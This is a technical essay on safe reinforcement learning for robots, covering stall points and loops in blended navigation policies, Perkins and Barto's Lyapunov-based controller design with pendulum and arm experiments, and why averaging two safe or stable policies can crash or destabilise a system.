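In theory this is still safe. By Nagumo's theorem, a robot that starts in a region stays there if, at every point of the boundary, its velocity points into the region or along the edge. *Planning Smooth and Safe Control Laws for a Unicycle Robot Among Obstacles* (Amiri, Sakçak and LaValle, 2026) uses the same theorem for its controller. But a robot moving along the edge has no margin for error. Suppose it moves at 1 metre per second along the inside wall of a round room with a radius of 5 metres, and updates its command ten times a second. Between updates it travels 0.1 metres in a straight line while the wall curves inwards, so it ends up about 1 millimetre into the wall (0.1²/(2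 × 5) = 0.001 metres).

A cap on k fixes this. With k = 0.95 and base vectors of length 1, the robot moves 5 millimetres away from the wall in the same tenth of a second, while the wall curves in by about 1 millimetre, leaving a gap of about 4 millimetres. The problem is plausible because the 1993 learner came close to the pure Neumann policy in the left-hand room.

### Stall points that attract the robot

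The remark about finite precision is correct. The gradients (2, 0) and (−1, 0) cancel at k = 2/3, which an ordinary computer cannot store because it has no exact binary representation. But a stall point can still trap a robot that never reaches it exactly.

Stall points are also less of a coincidence than they seem. Two gradients in the plane are parallel where one equation in two coordinates holds, and the solutions typically form a curve. Where the gradients are opposed along this curve, the critical weight is |∇Φ_D|/(|∇Φ_D| + |∇Φ_N|). Suppose this is 2/3 along one such stretch, and the learned k is 0.5 at one end and 0.8 at the other. If k varies continuously, it must equal 2/3 somewhere in between. A slightly different k moves the stall point a little but does not remove it.

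With a fixed k such a point is always a saddle, but a varying k can turn it into a trap. Let

Φ_D = 2x + 0.05(y² − x²) and Φ_N = −x + 0.05(y² − x²).

Both functions are harmonic, and their gradients at the origin are again (2, 0) and (−1, 0). Let k = 2/3 − x/10, so that the robot relies slightly more on the Neumann policy in the west and on the Dirichlet policy in the east. The mixed velocity is then (−0.2x, −0.1y), which points back towards the origin from every side. A robot that starts 1 metre east and 1 metre north of the origin is within about 5 centimetres of it after 30 seconds. The robot keeps slowing down, but the gradients never cancel exactly.

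Checking each state for cancellation does not help here. The robot moves west just east of the origin, where k is slightly below 2/3, and east just west of it, where k is slightly above 2/3. Both states pass the check, but the robot moves back toward the origin from either side. The algorithm would have to keep k on one side of the critical value along the whole stretch where the gradients are opposed.

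Attracting stall points occur in other controllers with safety proofs. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, found them in controllers that use barrier functions, even for linear systems with a single convex obstacle. Mestres and colleagues showed that, for runtime filters in the plane, if every unwanted stall point around one bounded obstacle is either a saddle or a trap, there is exactly one more saddle than there are traps. The best case is one saddle and no trap, and if there are three stall points, one is a trap.

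A trap would probably have been temporary for the 1993 robot. Every time step lowers the robot's payoff, so the estimate for the current k keeps falling until another value has a better estimate and the robot moves off. The training trials ended only at the goal, so the robot must have escaped any trap it met during training. A robot that has finished learning and follows a fixed k(s) cannot escape this way.

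### A condition that repairs the arrival argument

One extra condition deals with stall points and loops together, although it is not in the paper either. It requires the two gradients to have a positive inner product, ∇Φ_D · ∇Φ_N > 0, so that the base policies always point less than 90° apart. As the robot follows the mixture, the two potentials change at the rates

dΦ_D/dt = −(1 − k)|∇Φ_D|² − k ∇Φ_D · ∇Φ_N

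dΦ_N/dt = −(1 − k) ∇Φ_D · ∇Φ_N − k|∇Φ_N|².

Under the condition, both rates are negative for every k from 0 to 1, so every mixture lowers both potentials. With gradients (2, 0) and (1, 1) and k = 0.5, for example, Φ_D falls at a rate of 3 and Φ_N at a rate of 2. The robot therefore cannot stall, which would leave both potentials unchanged, or loop, which would return both to their old values. The argument does not need a surface L, and it holds however k varies between 0 and 1. For example, k may depend on the velocity, jump between values or change during a run because the robot is learning.

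The condition cannot hold at the walls themselves, where the gradients are perpendicular and their inner product is exactly zero. But the sum Φ_D + Φ_N still falls there, and it can serve as the Lyapunov function. It even gives a time limit. If both potentials lie between 0 and 1 and both gradients have a length of at least 0.1 outside the goal region, the sum starts at no more than 2 and falls by at least 0.01 per second, so the robot arrives within 200 seconds. (In a perfectly square corner both gradients shrink to zero, so this bound needs rounded corners.)

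A designer can test the condition before any learning by computing the inner product in every cell of the grid. However, the test will usually fail around a free-standing obstacle. As Elamvazhuthi (2026) notes in *Noise-Induced Navigation in Non-convex Domains and Compact Manifolds*, no smooth policy can bring a robot to the goal from every starting point in a bounded space with such obstacles. Somewhere behind the obstacle, the starting points from which the robot passes on the left meet those from which it passes on the right. Φ_D has a saddle there, and its gradient takes every direction near the saddle. Unless the gradient of Φ_N is also zero at the saddle, the two gradients are exactly opposed at some point nearby.

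This also means that the paper's claim is too strong for any map with a free-standing obstacle. Even the pure Dirichlet policy leaves a robot stuck if it starts exactly on the saddle. The most one can ask for is arrival from almost every starting point. *Motion Planning and Collision Avoidance using Non-Gradient Vector Fields* (Panagou, 2014) claims this for circular obstacles. Panagou blends non-gradient fields and studies their stall points directly to make sure that none of them attracts the robot away from the goal. Elamvazhuthi instead adds random disturbances that push the robot off a saddle and fade to zero at the goal.

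In the 1993 scheme, a limit on k would achieve much the same. Where the inner product is negative, Φ_D still falls as long as

k < |∇Φ_D|²/(|∇Φ_D|² − ∇Φ_D · ∇Φ_N).

For (2, 0) and (−1, 0), the limit is 4/(4 + 2) = 2/3, the critical value found earlier. A robot that stays within this limit and keeps k below 1 always moves downhill on Φ_D. It cannot loop, and it can stop short of the goal only at a level point of Φ_D, where a small push toward lower Φ_D makes it move on and not return. It loses some speed because it cannot rely fully on the Neumann policy where the two policies disagree.

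Amiri and colleagues use a similar inner-product argument in their 2026 planner. They divide the free space into triangles and assign each triangle a direction that leads into the next one on the way to the goal. At a shared edge, the robot follows the average of the two triangles' directions. The direction from the triangle it is leaving has a positive inner product with the direction out of that triangle, and the direction from the next triangle has an inner product that is zero or positive, so the average also takes the robot across the edge. The sequence never repeats a triangle, so the robot cannot loop.

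### Bounded acceleration

The proof assumes that the robot moves exactly as the mixture specifies. Singh and colleagues concede that the guarantee "does not strictly hold" for a robot with limited acceleration, such as the one they simulated, so the proof does not cover their experiments.

For illustration, if a robot is moving at a speed v of 2 metres per second and its maximum deceleration a is 2 metres per second squared, the formula from the earlier braking example, v²/(2a), gives a stopping distance of 2²/(2 × 2) = 1 metre. If the robot is heading straight for a wall half a metre away, it will hit the wall at about 1.4 metres per second even if it brakes as hard as it can. No choice of k can prevent the collision, even though the mixture points away from the wall.

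At slightly greater distances, the outcome depends on k. Suppose the same robot is 1.2 metres from the wall and always accelerates at full strength in the direction of the mixture. With k = 0, it accelerates directly away from the wall and stops 0.2 metres short of it. With k = 0.5 and base vectors of equal length, it accelerates at 45° to the wall, so only 1.41 of its 2 metres per second squared slows its approach. It would need 1.41 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at about 0.8 metres per second. The policy class therefore contains policies that crash, and the learner can choose them.

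The actual robot fed the mixture to a proportional-derivative controller, which takes the current speed into account and may brake earlier than this, but it cannot exceed the acceleration limit a either. A robot at distance d from a wall is safe only if it keeps its speed towards the wall below √(2ad), which is 1 metre per second at a distance of a quarter of a metre. The simulated robot had no speed limit, and its payoff rewarded it for arriving as quickly as possible.

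## 1997 to 2002: designing the choices so that every choice is safe

Singh and colleagues started with two existing policies and then argued that every mixture of them was safe. Perkins and Barto (2002) worked in the reverse order in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, first choosing a Lyapunov function and then building a set of controllers that all lower it. Their learner can switch between these controllers in any order but does not blend them.

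### Partial programs and sets of controllers

Other researchers had already begun to restrict what a learner can do. In *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines* (1997), Parr and Russell had a programmer write part of the robot's behaviour and leave some decisions to the learner. Their example was a simulated maze of hallways with about 3,600 states. The learner chose only which direction to take at each intersection and whether to back away or follow the wall at each obstacle. Ordinary Q-learning needed 9 million steps to perform as well as the restricted learner did after 270,000.

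Parr and Russell proved that their algorithm finds the best policy consistent with the program, which may not be the best policy overall. They wanted to speed up learning, not to prevent damage, so a programmer could still write a program that let the learner choose unsafe actions.

In *Learning to Coordinate Controllers* (1997), Huber and Grupen, a co-author of the 1993 paper, did include safety. Their learner selected which of several feedback controllers to activate, and the designer could impose safety constraints beforehand. Using this method, a four-legged robot learned in a single trial how to turn. Perkins and Barto considered the method close in spirit to their own work, but they also wanted to guarantee that the robot completes its task.

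### Five properties

Perkins and Barto define five properties that a designer may want to guarantee. In each, T is a set of states that the designer chooses.

1. Remain in T: a run that starts in T never leaves it.
2. Reach T: the run enters T at some time.
3. Reach and remain in T: from some time on, the state is always in T.
4. Spend infinite time in T: the state may leave T, but it always returns.
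5. Converge to T: the distance to T shrinks towards zero.

If T contains the safe states, the first property is forward invariance. If T is the goal, the second is arrival. Convergence does not imply arrival, because a robot that halves its distance to the goal every second never reaches it. The infinite-time property is for systems that no controller can hold in place. Each property can hold for certain or with probability 1, meaning that the runs that violate it have a total probability of zero.

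No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary system with infinitely many states has one of these properties. Perkins and Barto therefore restricted the learner's actions instead of checking what it had learned.

### A time limit for any sequence of choices

Their Theorem 1 concerns a function L that is positive in every state outside T. If every allowed action from every state outside T either leads into T or lowers L by at least a fixed amount Δ > 0, the robot enters T within L(s₀)/Δ steps, rounded up, where s₀ is its starting state.

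To prove this, let k be that number of steps and suppose that the robot is still outside T after k steps. Each step has lowered L by at least Δ, so L is now at most L(s₀) − kΔ. Because k is at least L(s₀)/Δ, that bound is zero or less. But L is positive everywhere outside T, so the robot must have entered T within k steps.

For example, if L(s₀) = 7.3 and Δ = 0.5, then L(s₀)/Δ = 14.6, so the limit is 15 steps. After 14 steps outside T, L is at most 7.3 − 7 = 0.3. Another drop of 0.5 would make it negative, which is impossible outside T, so the 15th step must end in T.

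The fixed minimum Δ is essential. If the drops were 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, L would fall at every step but by less than 1 in total, and a robot that started at L = 7.3 would never reach the goal.

The theorem holds however the learner chooses. It also limits how far the robot can stray, because L is never above L(s₀) at the end of a step. If L falls throughout each step and the region where L is at most L(s₀) contains no obstacles, the robot cannot hit one.

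The learner can switch controllers mid-run without losing the guarantee, because they all lower the same function and each continues the descent where the previous one stopped. *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (2026) applies this principle to a drone's controllers. The theorem covers switching between controllers, and whether it extends to blending them is a separate question.

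According to Perkins and Barto, control engineers had known since at least 1960 that a system can descend the same Lyapunov function in several ways, and that a designer can use this freedom to reduce costs. Perkins and Barto saw their main contribution as giving this freedom to a learning system, whose behaviour may not be trustworthy.

### Random disturbances

Random disturbances may leave a robot with no action that is certain to lower L, so Theorem 2 sets weaker conditions. L must have an upper limit U outside T. At every step, with probability at least q, the learner must choose an action that has a probability of at least p of taking the robot into T or lowering L by Δ. Under these conditions, the robot eventually enters T with probability 1.

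The proof looks for an unbroken series of drops. Each step produces a drop with a probability of at least pq. Let n be U/Δ, rounded up. By the reasoning of Theorem 1, n drops in a row bring the robot into T from any state, and the probability of such a series is at least (pq)ⁿ. The probability that it fails to occur in each of m successive blocks of n steps is at most

(1 − (pq)ⁿ)ᵐ,

which approaches zero as m grows.

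This guarantee is much weaker than the first. With U = 7.3, Δ = 0.5 and pq = 0.9, n is 15 and a block succeeds with a probability of at least 0.9¹⁵, or about 0.21. After 20 blocks, which is 300 steps, there may still be a 1% chance that the robot has not arrived. Theorem 1 would have guaranteed arrival in 15 steps. With pq = 0.1, a block's guaranteed chance of success is only 10⁻¹⁵, which makes the bound useless in practice. L can also rise between drops, so the robot may move further from T than it was at the start.

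Perkins, Engelbrecht and Barto (2000), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, had proved an earlier version of this theorem and compared three designs. The strictest allows only actions that lower L by at least a minimum amount. A looser design lets the learner take any action that doesn't raise L, and at each step a stable controller has a fixed chance of taking over and lowering L. The loosest uses the stable controller in the same way but lets the learner take any action the rest of the time.

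Suppose the stable controller takes over on one step in a hundred and needs to lower L 15 times to reach the target. A learner that cannot raise L cannot undo these drops, so reaching the target takes 1,500 steps on average even if the learner contributes nothing. An unrestricted learner might undo every drop, so in the worst case the 15 drops would have to come in a row, which would take about 10³⁰ steps on average.

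Real learners are trained to reach the target, so they do far better than this. When Perkins and colleagues simulated a pendulum, the unrestricted learner was much slower than the others at first. After 100,000 trials it was the fastest in tests, beating the stable controller by about 6%. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) also combines a learned policy with a goal-reaching fallback, but it uses the learned policy's value estimates to choose between them.

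### Raising the energy of a pendulum

Perkins and Barto's first example in 2002 is a pendulum that a weak motor has to swing up and balance. Its angle θ is zero when it points straight up. In units where the pendulum's length, its mass and the strength of gravity are all 1, it obeys

θ̈ = sin θ + u.

Here θ̈ is the angular acceleration and u is the motor's torque, which is at most 0.225 in either direction. Gravity's torque reaches 1 when the pendulum is horizontal, so the motor cannot lift it directly. It can hold the pendulum at most about 13° from its hanging position. To get higher, the pendulum has to gather energy by swinging back and forth.

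With θ̇ as the angular velocity, the mechanical energy is

E = 1 + cos θ + ½θ̇².

E is 0 when the pendulum hangs at rest and 2 when it balances upright. It changes at the rate

dE/dt = −θ̇ sin θ + θ̇θ̈ = −θ̇ sin θ + θ̇(sin θ + u) = θ̇u.

The gravity terms cancel, so the energy rises whenever the motor pushes in the direction of motion. Once E is 2, the motor can switch off, and the pendulum swings up and comes ever closer to the upright position. Perkins and Barto therefore used L = 2 − E as the Lyapunov function and the states with E = 2 as the target set.

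The obvious controller, which always pushes at full strength in the direction of motion, can nearly stall the pendulum 13° from the hanging position, where the motor's torque can balance gravity. A pendulum that is almost at rest there stays slow, so its energy barely rises, much as the 1993 robot could slow down near a stall point. Perkins and Barto's controller halves the torque when the pendulum is slow and close to such a position.

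They built a full-torque and a half-torque version of this controller and proved that each raises E by at least a fixed amount every second in any state, so Theorem 1 applies to any sequence of the two. E also never exceeds 2, so the learner cannot make the pendulum spin dangerously fast. The proof accounts for both the pendulum's momentum and the motor's limited strength, which the 1993 proof did not do for its robot.

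### Four learners on the pendulum

Perkins and Barto used Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, to train four agents to bring the pendulum upright as quickly as possible. Each agent selected a controller every second, choosing at random one time in ten. Each of the 20,000 learning trials started with the pendulum hanging at rest. A test trial without learning or random choices followed each learning trial. A trial ended after 900 steps if the pendulum had not reached the goal. Perkins and Barto ran the whole experiment 25 times.

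The agents differed in which controllers they could choose. A constant-torque controller pushes at full strength in one direction regardless of the motion, and the balancing controller works only near the upright position.

| Available controllers | First 10 tests that reached the goal | Mean time, first 10 tests | Mean time, last 1,000 tests | Longest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two energy-raising | 100% | 25.4 s | 21.0 s | 35.2 s |
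| Two energy-raising, two constant-torque | 96.0% | 70.7 s | 19.8 s | Timed out |
| Two constant-torque | 82.4% | 222 s | 19.5 s | Timed out |
| Two constant-torque, one balancing | 50.4% | 584 s | 18.7 s | Timed out |

Only the agent that had to raise the energy reached the goal in every learning trial and every test. An agent that had the energy-raising controllers but could also choose constant torque might choose constant torque every time, and the pendulum would then swing in a cycle that never reaches the required energy. This agent always reached the goal in learning trials, because its random choices broke such cycles, but some of its tests, which had no random choices, ran out of time.

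Theorem 2 covers those learning trials. Perkins and Barto apply it with q = 0.1, but only two of the four controllers raise the energy, so a random choice guarantees only q = 0.05. The conclusion is the same with either value.

The final policy of the most restricted agent was 12% slower than that of the agent in the last row. Most of the difference arose because the pendulum gains energy at the rate θ̇u, so the motor can add little near the end of each swing, when the pendulum is slow. It is better to push briefly against the motion there, which loses a little energy but turns the pendulum round sooner. The restricted agent could only switch to the weaker controller near the turn, but this was still enough to beat the full-torque controller's time of 24.8 seconds. The agent in the last row could also keep pushing during the final rise instead of coasting, which gave it a further advantage.

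The restriction barely hurt performance while the agents were still exploring. In the last 1,000 learning trials, the restricted agent averaged 21.2 seconds, and the other three averaged between 21.0 and 22.3. Choosing randomly among good controllers does little harm, so a robot that never stops exploring would have gained little from lifting the restriction.

### A disturbed pendulum and a robot arm

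The second problem adds random disturbances to the pendulum's angle, so no controller can keep it upright forever. The agent must keep it within about 30° of upright for as much of each 999-second trial as possible. The pendulum returns to this region infinitely often under any controller, because the disturbances alone eventually carry it there. Perkins and Barto acknowledge that this makes the guarantee very weak.

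They gave one agent three controllers that all return the pendulum to the upright region by adding energy when E is below 2 and braking when it is above. The controllers differ only within that region, where one pushes left, one pushes right and one does nothing, so the agent only had to learn how to balance. A comparison agent chose among the same three torques everywhere. In the first test, the pendulum spent an average of 468 seconds outside the region under the agent with designed controllers and 922 seconds under the comparison agent. Over the last 100 tests, the averages were 193 and 203 seconds, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. The best single controller would have left it outside for about 570 seconds. Restricting the agent to the designed controllers made learning faster in this problem without making the final policy worse.

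The remaining two problems used a simulated arm with three joints, one without random disturbances and one with them. The arm had to reach a fully extended horizontal position, and the cost increased with its distance from that position and with the torque it used. Perkins and Barto found that agents with constant-torque actions almost never succeeded, so they gave the comparison agents well-designed controllers too.

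One standard controller, A₁, computes torques that cancel the arm's natural dynamics and then steers the simplified system to the goal. The method used to design A₁ also supplies a Lyapunov function, L. Two variants of A₁ approach the goal faster or more gently. Two other controllers fold the arm, which makes it easier to swing but does not bring it to the goal. All four of these alternatives can raise L, so Perkins and Barto let each one control the arm only while L is at least 0.1 and falling by at least 0.1 per second. Otherwise A₁ takes over. This rule works much like a runtime filter, and with it even a controller that heads for the wrong position lowers L.

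Both the restricted agents and the comparison agents chose among A₁ and the four controllers, but only the restricted agents had to follow this rule.

| | Restricted, no disturbances | Comparison, no disturbances | Restricted, disturbances | Comparison, disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean test cost, first 10 rounds | 445 | 2,219 | 458 | 1,168 |
| Mean test cost, last 100 rounds | 320 | 284 | 327 | 308 |
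| Mean cost while exploring, last 100 rounds | 353 | 442 | 360 | 474 |
| Costliest single test | 2,412 | 244,510 | 2,488 | 244,580 |
| Longest test | 10.9 s | Timed out | 12.4 s | Timed out |

Each round contained one learning trial and one test from each of nine starting positions. All four agents eventually did better than A₁ alone, which had a cost of 434 without disturbances and 448 with them. The restriction raised the final cost by 13% without disturbances and 6% with them, but the worst test of a comparison agent had about 100 times the cost of the worst test of a restricted one. The early average of 2,219 is uncertain by 1,900 in either direction, probably because a few disastrous tests dominate it.

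These experiments are better evidence about reaching a goal than about avoiding collisions. None of the four problems contains an obstacle, and Perkins and Barto ran all of them in simulation. For a robot among walls, a designer would need a function L that also keeps the robot away from the walls as L decreases.

### Finding a suitable Lyapunov function

Perkins and Barto had two reservations about their method. The restriction may exclude acceptable policies that are better than any it allows, as it did for the pendulum and the arm. A suitable Lyapunov function may also be hard to find for a given problem.

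There is still no general way to construct a Lyapunov function. *SLyM* (Fu, Li and You, 2026) uses a language model to propose the function's terms, such as x² or x·eˣ, and then finds their coefficients by numerical optimisation. It found acceptable functions for 92 of 109 examples from the control literature, compared with 68 for the next best method, and for 54% of 600 artificially generated systems. Some of the acceptance checks were numerical, so not every accepted function has a complete proof. The method also works on systems whose controller is already fixed. That would be enough to start with, because Perkins and Barto's rule for the arm needs a Lyapunov function for only one controller.

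Another limitation is that Perkins and Barto derived their functions from exact equations of motion. They point out that with such equations a robot can learn in simulation, where safety during learning is not an issue. Safe learning on the robot itself is most useful when the equations are partly unknown, but it is then harder to show that every action lowers L. They suggested using a single function that works for a class of possible systems and conjectured that their method would then extend to partly unknown equations, but they did not test this.

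### Their view of the 1993 method

Perkins and Barto say the method of Singh and colleagues is quite similar to their own. They treat the two harmonic functions as Lyapunov functions and write that a robot can follow any convex combination of the functions' gradients without colliding, but they do not claim that it will reach the goal. They warn that combining two Lyapunov functions in this way generally "does not retain the beneficial properties of either".

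## When a mixture of safe policies is unsafe

Perkins and Barto warned about combining Lyapunov functions, but averaging the actions of two policies can also fail. The average can hit an obstacle that each policy would avoid alone, or fail to bring a system to rest when each policy would do so. By about 2020, control theorists and researchers in shared control, where a person and a program steer a machine together, had explained why this happens and identified conditions that prevent it.

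### Passing on the left and on the right

Suppose a robot can set its velocity directly, and the centre of a round obstacle, 1 metre in radius, lies 3 metres to the east. Policy A drives east and north at 1 metre per second each until the robot has moved 2 metres north, then turns due east. Policy B does the same to the south. Both stay at least 1 metre from the obstacle. If the robot averages the two policies' velocities with equal weights, the northward and southward parts cancel, so it drives due east and hits the obstacle after 2 seconds.

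The blend brings the robot to places that neither policy would have reached alone, such as a point 10 centimetres in front of the obstacle. From there the robot would crash even if it followed only policy A, because driving north-east no longer clears the obstacle.

Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, described how combining two safe commands can be unsafe in shared control. The standard method, used in many assistive wheelchairs, is linear blending, which sends the machine a weighted average of the person's command and the program's. If the person is steering safely past one side of an obstacle and the program's command would go past the other, near-equal weights can cause a collision. Giving the program nearly all the weight avoids this but overrides a person who was steering safely, and giving the person nearly all the weight removes the assistance.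 Trautman supported this with a mathematical argument and diagrams but no experiments.

Trautman's remedy is to keep several possible routes for both the person and the program, each with a probability, and to choose the most probable combination. If the person steers left, the program can switch to its second-best route, which also passes on the left.

### Two stable policies with an unstable average

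The second failure needs no obstacle. Let x and y be two errors that a controller should bring to zero, such as a robot's deviations from its intended position along two axes. Two policies make the errors change as follows:

- Policy 1: ẋ = −x + 10y, ẏ = −y
- Policy 2: ẋ = −x, ẏ = 10x − y

As matrices, these are [[−1, 10], [0, −1]] and [[−1, 0], [10, −1]]. The only eigenvalue of each is −1, so both policies are stable and all errors eventually decay to zero. Under policy 1, starting from x = y = 1, x rises to about 4.1 in the first second because y pushes it up. But y is decaying, so x then decays to zero too.

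With equal weights, the equations become ẋ = −x + 5y and ẏ = 5x − y, so each error now adds to the other's rate of change. The matrix [[−1, 5], [5, −1]] has eigenvalues 4 and −6. Because one eigenvalue is positive, some errors grow exponentially. From x = y = 1, both errors reach about 55 after one second.

Weighting the mixture heavily toward one policy hardly helps. If policy 1 has weight w, the larger eigenvalue is −1 + 10√(w(1 − w)), which is positive for every w between about 0.01 and 0.99. The strength of the coupling matters more. *Convergence and sample complexity of gradient methods for the model-free linear quadratic* (2019) uses a pair of the same form with slightly less than 2 in place of 10. Every mixture of that pair is stable, but the equal mixture approaches the limit of stability as the coupling approaches 2.

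Under a linear policy, the action is a weighted sum of the state's components, and engineers call these weights gains. A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. The examples therefore show that the set of stabilising gains is not always convex. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2018) proves this for systems that move in discrete steps, using two policies for a state with three components. Working through the matrices shows that each policy alone brings every state exactly to zero within three steps, whereas their average multiplies some errors by about 2.2 at every step.

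### Policies that share a barrier function

In both examples, the two policies are safe or stable for different reasons. Policies A and B keep the robot in different regions, and the two linear policies have no Lyapunov function in common. If they had one, the average would lower it too and could not be unstable. (For linear policies, a set of matrix inequalities tests whether a quadratic function of this kind exists.)

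For collisions, the remedy is to have all base policies satisfy the same barrier inequality. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, consider systems of the form

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u,

where x is the whole state, u is the action, f describes how the state changes without any action and g describes the effect of the action. Such dynamics are called affine in the action. Doubling the action doubles its effect, although the effect may differ from state to state. A robot that commands its velocity or acceleration usually fits this form.

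For a barrier function h, which is non-negative on the safe set, the inequality is

∇h · f(x) + ∇h · g(x)u ≥ −α(h(x)).

The left side is the rate at which h changes. Because α is increasing and α(0) = 0, h can fall quickly far from the boundary but not at all once it reaches 0. With α(h) = h, for example, h can shrink no faster than e^(−t), so it never becomes negative.

In any one state, everything in this inequality except u is a known number or vector. It therefore has the form c · u ≥ b. If the actions u₁ and u₂ both satisfy it, multiplying by the weights and adding gives

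c · (w₁u₁ + w₂u₂) ≥ (w₁ + w₂)b = b,

so the blended action satisfies it too. The same calculation works for any number of policies, and for several obstacles if every base policy satisfies the inequality for each of them. The blend also respects the motors' limits if the set of possible actions is convex.

Because the calculation concerns one state at a time, the weights may differ from state to state. Ames and colleagues prove that a policy keeps the safe set forward invariant if it satisfies the inequality everywhere, it is Lipschitz continuous, and ∇h is not zero on the boundary. Lipschitz continuity means that a small change in the state changes the action by at most a proportionate amount. A mixture with smooth weights meets this condition if the base policies do. Sudden switches violate it, but if there are finitely many in any finite period, the theorem still applies to each stretch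 between them.

Checking the shared inequality would also have revealed the problem with limited acceleration in the 1993 method. In the earlier example, a robot 1.2 metres from a wall approached it at 2 metres per second and could brake at up to 2 metres per second squared. The barrier function h = d − v²/(2a) is therefore 1.2 − 1 = 0.2. With α(h) = h, the inequality requires braking of at least a(1 − h/v) = 1.8 metres per second squared. Two policies that both brake at least this hard can be mixed safely in any proportion. The Neumann direction violates the inequality because it runs along the wall and does not brake. The equal mixture braked at only 1.41 metres per second squared and hit the wall.

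The argument applies only to actions proposed for the same state. A designer might instead find safe actions at a few sample states and interpolate between them. Mousavi, Tan and Ames (2026), in *From Vertices to Convex Hulls*, give a counterexample with one state variable x and one action u between 0 and 10. The action has to satisfy both

−(x − 4)²u − x + 10 ≥ 0 and u − x ≥ 0.

At x = 0, u = 0.5 is safe, and at x = 3, u = 3 is safe. At x = 1.5, halfway between them, the first condition requires u to be at most 1.36 and the second requires it to be at least 1.5, so no safe action exists. Mousavi and colleagues prove that interpolation works under additional conditions. For example, it works if the action has the same effect on the constraints in every state and the remaining terms are concave, meaning that their value at the average of two states is at least the average of their values at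 those states.

Plain averaging is not enough for policies with different barrier functions. *SafeSpace* (2026) combines the barrier functions and proves, under a compatibility assumption, that one continuous controller can keep the system within the union of their safe sets. This controller is designed from the combined function, not by blending the original policies.

### From a crash to a standstill

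This method can repair the left and right policies. Let h be the robot's distance from the obstacle's surface, and let α(h) = h. On the line straight towards the obstacle, the inequality limits the eastward speed to h metres per second. Under both policies, the robot now slows its eastward motion within 1 metre of the obstacle but still moves sideways at 1 metre per second, north under one policy and south under the other.

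With equal weights, the sideways parts still cancel. The robot drives east at full speed for one second, until it is 1 metre from the surface, and then slows down. Five seconds later it is about 7 millimetres away and has almost stopped. The shared barrier prevents a collision, but the robot never gets past the obstacle.

Trautman (2017), in *Breaking the Human-Robot Deadlock*, describes the same two outcomes in shared control. When the program steers left around an obstacle and the person steers right, a robot using the usual methods can only freeze or collide. Adding a safeguard that ignores unsafe human commands does not resolve this. In an example from *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (Trautman, 2016), a driver merging into heavy traffic spots a gap, but the program classifies every route as unsafe and overrides the driver, so the car stays where it is.

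A penalty for every second gives the learner an incentive to move its weights away from the deadlock, and here any clear preference for one side helps. But the barrier inequality itself does not require progress. Deadlock also affects runtime filters that enforce such inequalities, and *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) lists it among the open problems. A safe blend can also oscillate. In *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025), a provably safe blend with a backup controller did so at the boundary of the safe set.

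### Blending policies that lower the same function

To guarantee arrival as well, one can try to extend Perkins and Barto's descent theorem from switching to blending. Their theorem concerns where the robot is at the end of each time step. Let the next state be affine in the action,

s′ = F(s) + G(s)a.

If the base actions would lead to the states s₁′, s₂′ and so on, then the blended action leads to their weighted average. Suppose that L is convex, which means that its value at an average of states is at most the average of its values there. If every base action lowers L by at least Δ, then

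L(w₁s₁′ + w₂s₂′ + …) ≤ w₁L(s₁′) + w₂L(s₂′) + … ≤ L(s) − Δ,

and the blend lowers L by at least Δ as well. For example, let L be the distance to the goal and Δ be 1 metre. If the robot is 10 metres away and two policies would bring it to within 8 and 9 metres, an equal blend brings it to within 8.5.

If every base action leads into the target set T, and T is convex, the mixture also leads into T. But if one action leads into T and another only lowers L, the mixture may do neither, even when L and T are both convex. For example, suppose a robot moves on a line, with L(s) = 1 + |s| and T the interval from 10 to 11. At s = 5, one policy moves the robot to 10, which is in T, and another moves it to 0, which lowers L from 6 to 1. The average of the two actions leaves the robot at 5, where it can stay forever.

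There is no such gap if T consists of exactly the states where L is at most some number c. Each action being blended then either leads into T, where L is at most c, or lowers L to at most L(s) − Δ. After the blended action, L is at most the larger of these two numbers, so the robot either enters T or lowers L by at least Δ. Perkins and Barto's time limit of L(s₀)/Δ steps, rounded up, therefore also holds for blends, even if the weights change at every step.

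This result is less useful among obstacles than in open space because, as with switching, it rules out collisions only if the region where L is at most L(s₀) contains no obstacle. When L is convex, that region is also convex and cannot surround an obstacle without containing it. The result also does not cover the pendulum, because 2 − E is not a convex function of the pendulum's angle and velocity. A blend of the two energy-raising controllers still cannot lower the energy, since dE/dt = θ̇u is proportional to the torque, but the minimum energy gain per second would need a new proof.

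A similar restriction applies to barrier functions in discrete time. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, require h(s′) ≥ (1 − η)h(s) at each step, with η between 0 and 1, and use only barrier functions that are affine in the state. Blending then preserves the inequality, but each such function describes a half-space, so several together describe a convex safe set. With longer steps and a round obstacle, one action may end safely north of the obstacle and another safely south of it, while their average ends inside it.

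### Choosing once per run or at every step

Suppose a robot collides in 1% of runs under policy A and 3% under policy B, and a fair coin flip before each run determines which one it follows. In 1,000 runs, it follows each policy about 500 times and collides about 5 times under A and 15 times under B, or in 2% of runs. When the policy is chosen at random once per run, the overall collision probability is the weighted average of the policies' collision probabilities, whatever the dynamics are.

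No such bound holds if the robot tosses the coin again at every step. Neither the original left policy nor the original right policy ever crashes from the given start, but suppose the robot chooses between them by tossing a coin every tenth of a second. At each step it moves 10 centimetres east and 10 centimetres either north or south. To get past the obstacle, it must be more than 1 metre north or south of its starting line after 30 steps, when it is level with the obstacle's centre. It must therefore take over 10 more steps in one direction than in the other, which happens in fewer than 10% of runs, so the mixture crashes in more than 90% of them.

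Switching quickly between the two linear policies is also unsafe. If the controller alternates between them every 0.1 seconds, the largest errors grow by a factor of about 2.1 every 0.2 seconds, almost as fast as under the equal blend. If each policy instead runs for 4 seconds at a time, the errors shrink by almost half over every 8-second cycle in the long run, because each policy has time to undo the growth it causes at first.

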